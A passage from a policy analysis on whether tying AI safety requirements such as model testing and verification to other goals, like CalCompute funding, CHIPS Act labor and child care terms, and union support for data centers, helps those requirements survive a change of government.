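On November 16 the agency proposed a funding plan for CalCompute that would tie it more closely to safety. Developers already paying independent organizations to verify their models would also pay a surcharge on those fees, and researchers could use the public computers to test advanced systems. A legislature that abolished verification would then also cut off CalCompute's income, so CalCompute's users would have a reason to defend the safety rules. The 2025 law gave them no such reason. However, the consortium's director, Daniel Romo, called safety oversight "a very important aspect" but "such a small aspect" of what communities need. If the state found another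 source of money, his group might care less about verification.

SB 53 has not yet faced a change of government in California. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, a few days after the CalCompute report is due.

### Chip awards after the election

The chip program has survived a change of party at the federal level. Calidas and Li, in *Beyond Rhetoric*, trace it to a law that Congress passed without funding at the end of President Trump's first term. Securing the money took another eighteen months of negotiation. They describe the coalition behind the 2022 law as an "unlikely mix" of interests in national security, jobs, worker support and social policy.

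That history supports the claim that a broad package can pass, but only for terms Congress knew about when it voted. The law itself required commitments to train workers and invest in communities. The Commerce Department added the child care rules in its February 2023 funding notice, six months after the vote, so those rules cannot have won any votes for the law.

Calidas and Li also describe a backlash after the Senate passed the same law hours before Democrats agreed among themselves on the Inflation Reduction Act, a partisan climate and health law. Republican leaders were furious, and many Republicans vowed to oppose any similar subsidy that might give a Democratic president a win. The climate law was a separate bill, so keeping a measure free of unrelated goals does not protect it from resentment over other legislation.

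In March 2025 President Trump called the chip law a "horrible, horrible thing", but his administration kept the program and rewrote its terms. GAO reported in August 2026 that the Commerce Department had amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Amendments for nine companies changed workforce terms, and some removed child care requirements. The department also dropped profit-sharing terms for two projects and revised them for a third.

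Intel's new terms went furthest. In return for a government stake then worth $8.9 billion, the department removed every construction and production milestone that Intel had not yet met, and Intel no longer has to report progress toward them. The department treated the six projects as complete because Intel had already spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. The milestones served the program's main goal, so a condition can be dropped even when it is central to a program. A future administration could similarly give up a model-testing clause in exchange for shares in an AI developer.

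Equity stakes now also affect new awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government shares worth $277 million in exchange for a grant of the same size. Such a grant is closer to an investment than a gift, so officials have less to offer in return for other conditions.

The terms that Congress wrote into the law have lasted better on paper. Applicants must still commit to investing in workers and communities, and one of the two funding notices still directs officials to consider plans for using small or disadvantaged suppliers. But the law did not protect the program's research arm. Congress had appropriated $11 billion for chip research, and the department canceled $7.8 billion in awards, including its award to the nonprofit running a national semiconductor center required by law. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements and estimated that the program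 had lost at least two years of planning because of the change. Writing terms into a statute gives auditors and Congress grounds to object, but it does not ensure that an unwilling department will carry them out.

### Would the building trades defend a project?

Nayak, the former Labor Department official, argues for wage terms on the grounds that a government that removes labor standards risks losing the building trades unions, an ally with supporters in both parties. Nayak writes that these unions lobby for chip factories, transit and housing, and that they are now often the ones "vocally defending" data centers under attack. They will also support faster permits before Congress and local boards.

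Such an ally would be valuable. Ortiz and Johnson (2026) report in *The data center backlash is here* that Californian legislators are rushing to regulate data centers amid public anger, while business groups lobby against regulation. Construction pay is a small share of a data center's cost, so even modest union support might justify a wage rule.

Nayak offers no data on whether labor terms cause that support. Unions would have reason to defend a large project that hired their members even if no federal rule set labor terms. Nayak describes them defending data centers while the main federal order on building them contains no wage requirement. State laws or private agreements may set labor terms for some of those projects, so this does not refute the claim. A fair test would compare how often unions defend projects with labor agreements and similar projects without them.

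Even if the claim is right, bundling may not help a safety requirement. A union defends a data center for the construction work and the pay. It gains nothing directly from a clause on model testing, and it would have a reason to oppose testing that threatened to delay construction. The union's support would protect the clause only if the clause and the project could not be separated, and the Intel amendments show that officials can remove one while keeping the other.

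### Bundling, party and legal form

The 2023 order combined several goals, came from a Democratic president, and rested largely on executive power. Any of these could explain why its reporting duty ended, and these cases are not enough to separate their effects. The chip law also combined several goals but had support from both parties and money from Congress, and it survived with different terms. SB 53, a statute that also combines several goals, has not yet faced a hostile government.

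Legal form seems to explain which measures survived better than bundling does. A president can revoke an order in a day, whereas Congress would have had to vote to repeal the chip law. Among the 2023 order's measures, the agency testing rules were backed by laws and survived in rewritten form. But the institute and the research computing program also lasted, though no law required either, because the new administration had uses for them.

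Isolating the effect of bundling would require comparing a narrow safety measure with a bundled one that had the same legal form and similar sponsors and faced the same new government. The federal land order does not provide this comparison, because it also combined safety terms with other goals and President Trump revoked it too. His own June 2026 order is narrower, but a Democratic successor who kept it might do so because they agree with testing models, not because the order is narrow.

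Congress may soon provide another case. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, wants the Congress that takes office in January to set federal safety standards. The group also hopes the new Democratic majority will pay more attention to consumer protection and to wider access to the benefits of technology. A law combining those goals with the safety standards would need President Trump's signature or a veto override, so it would probably need Republican votes from the start.
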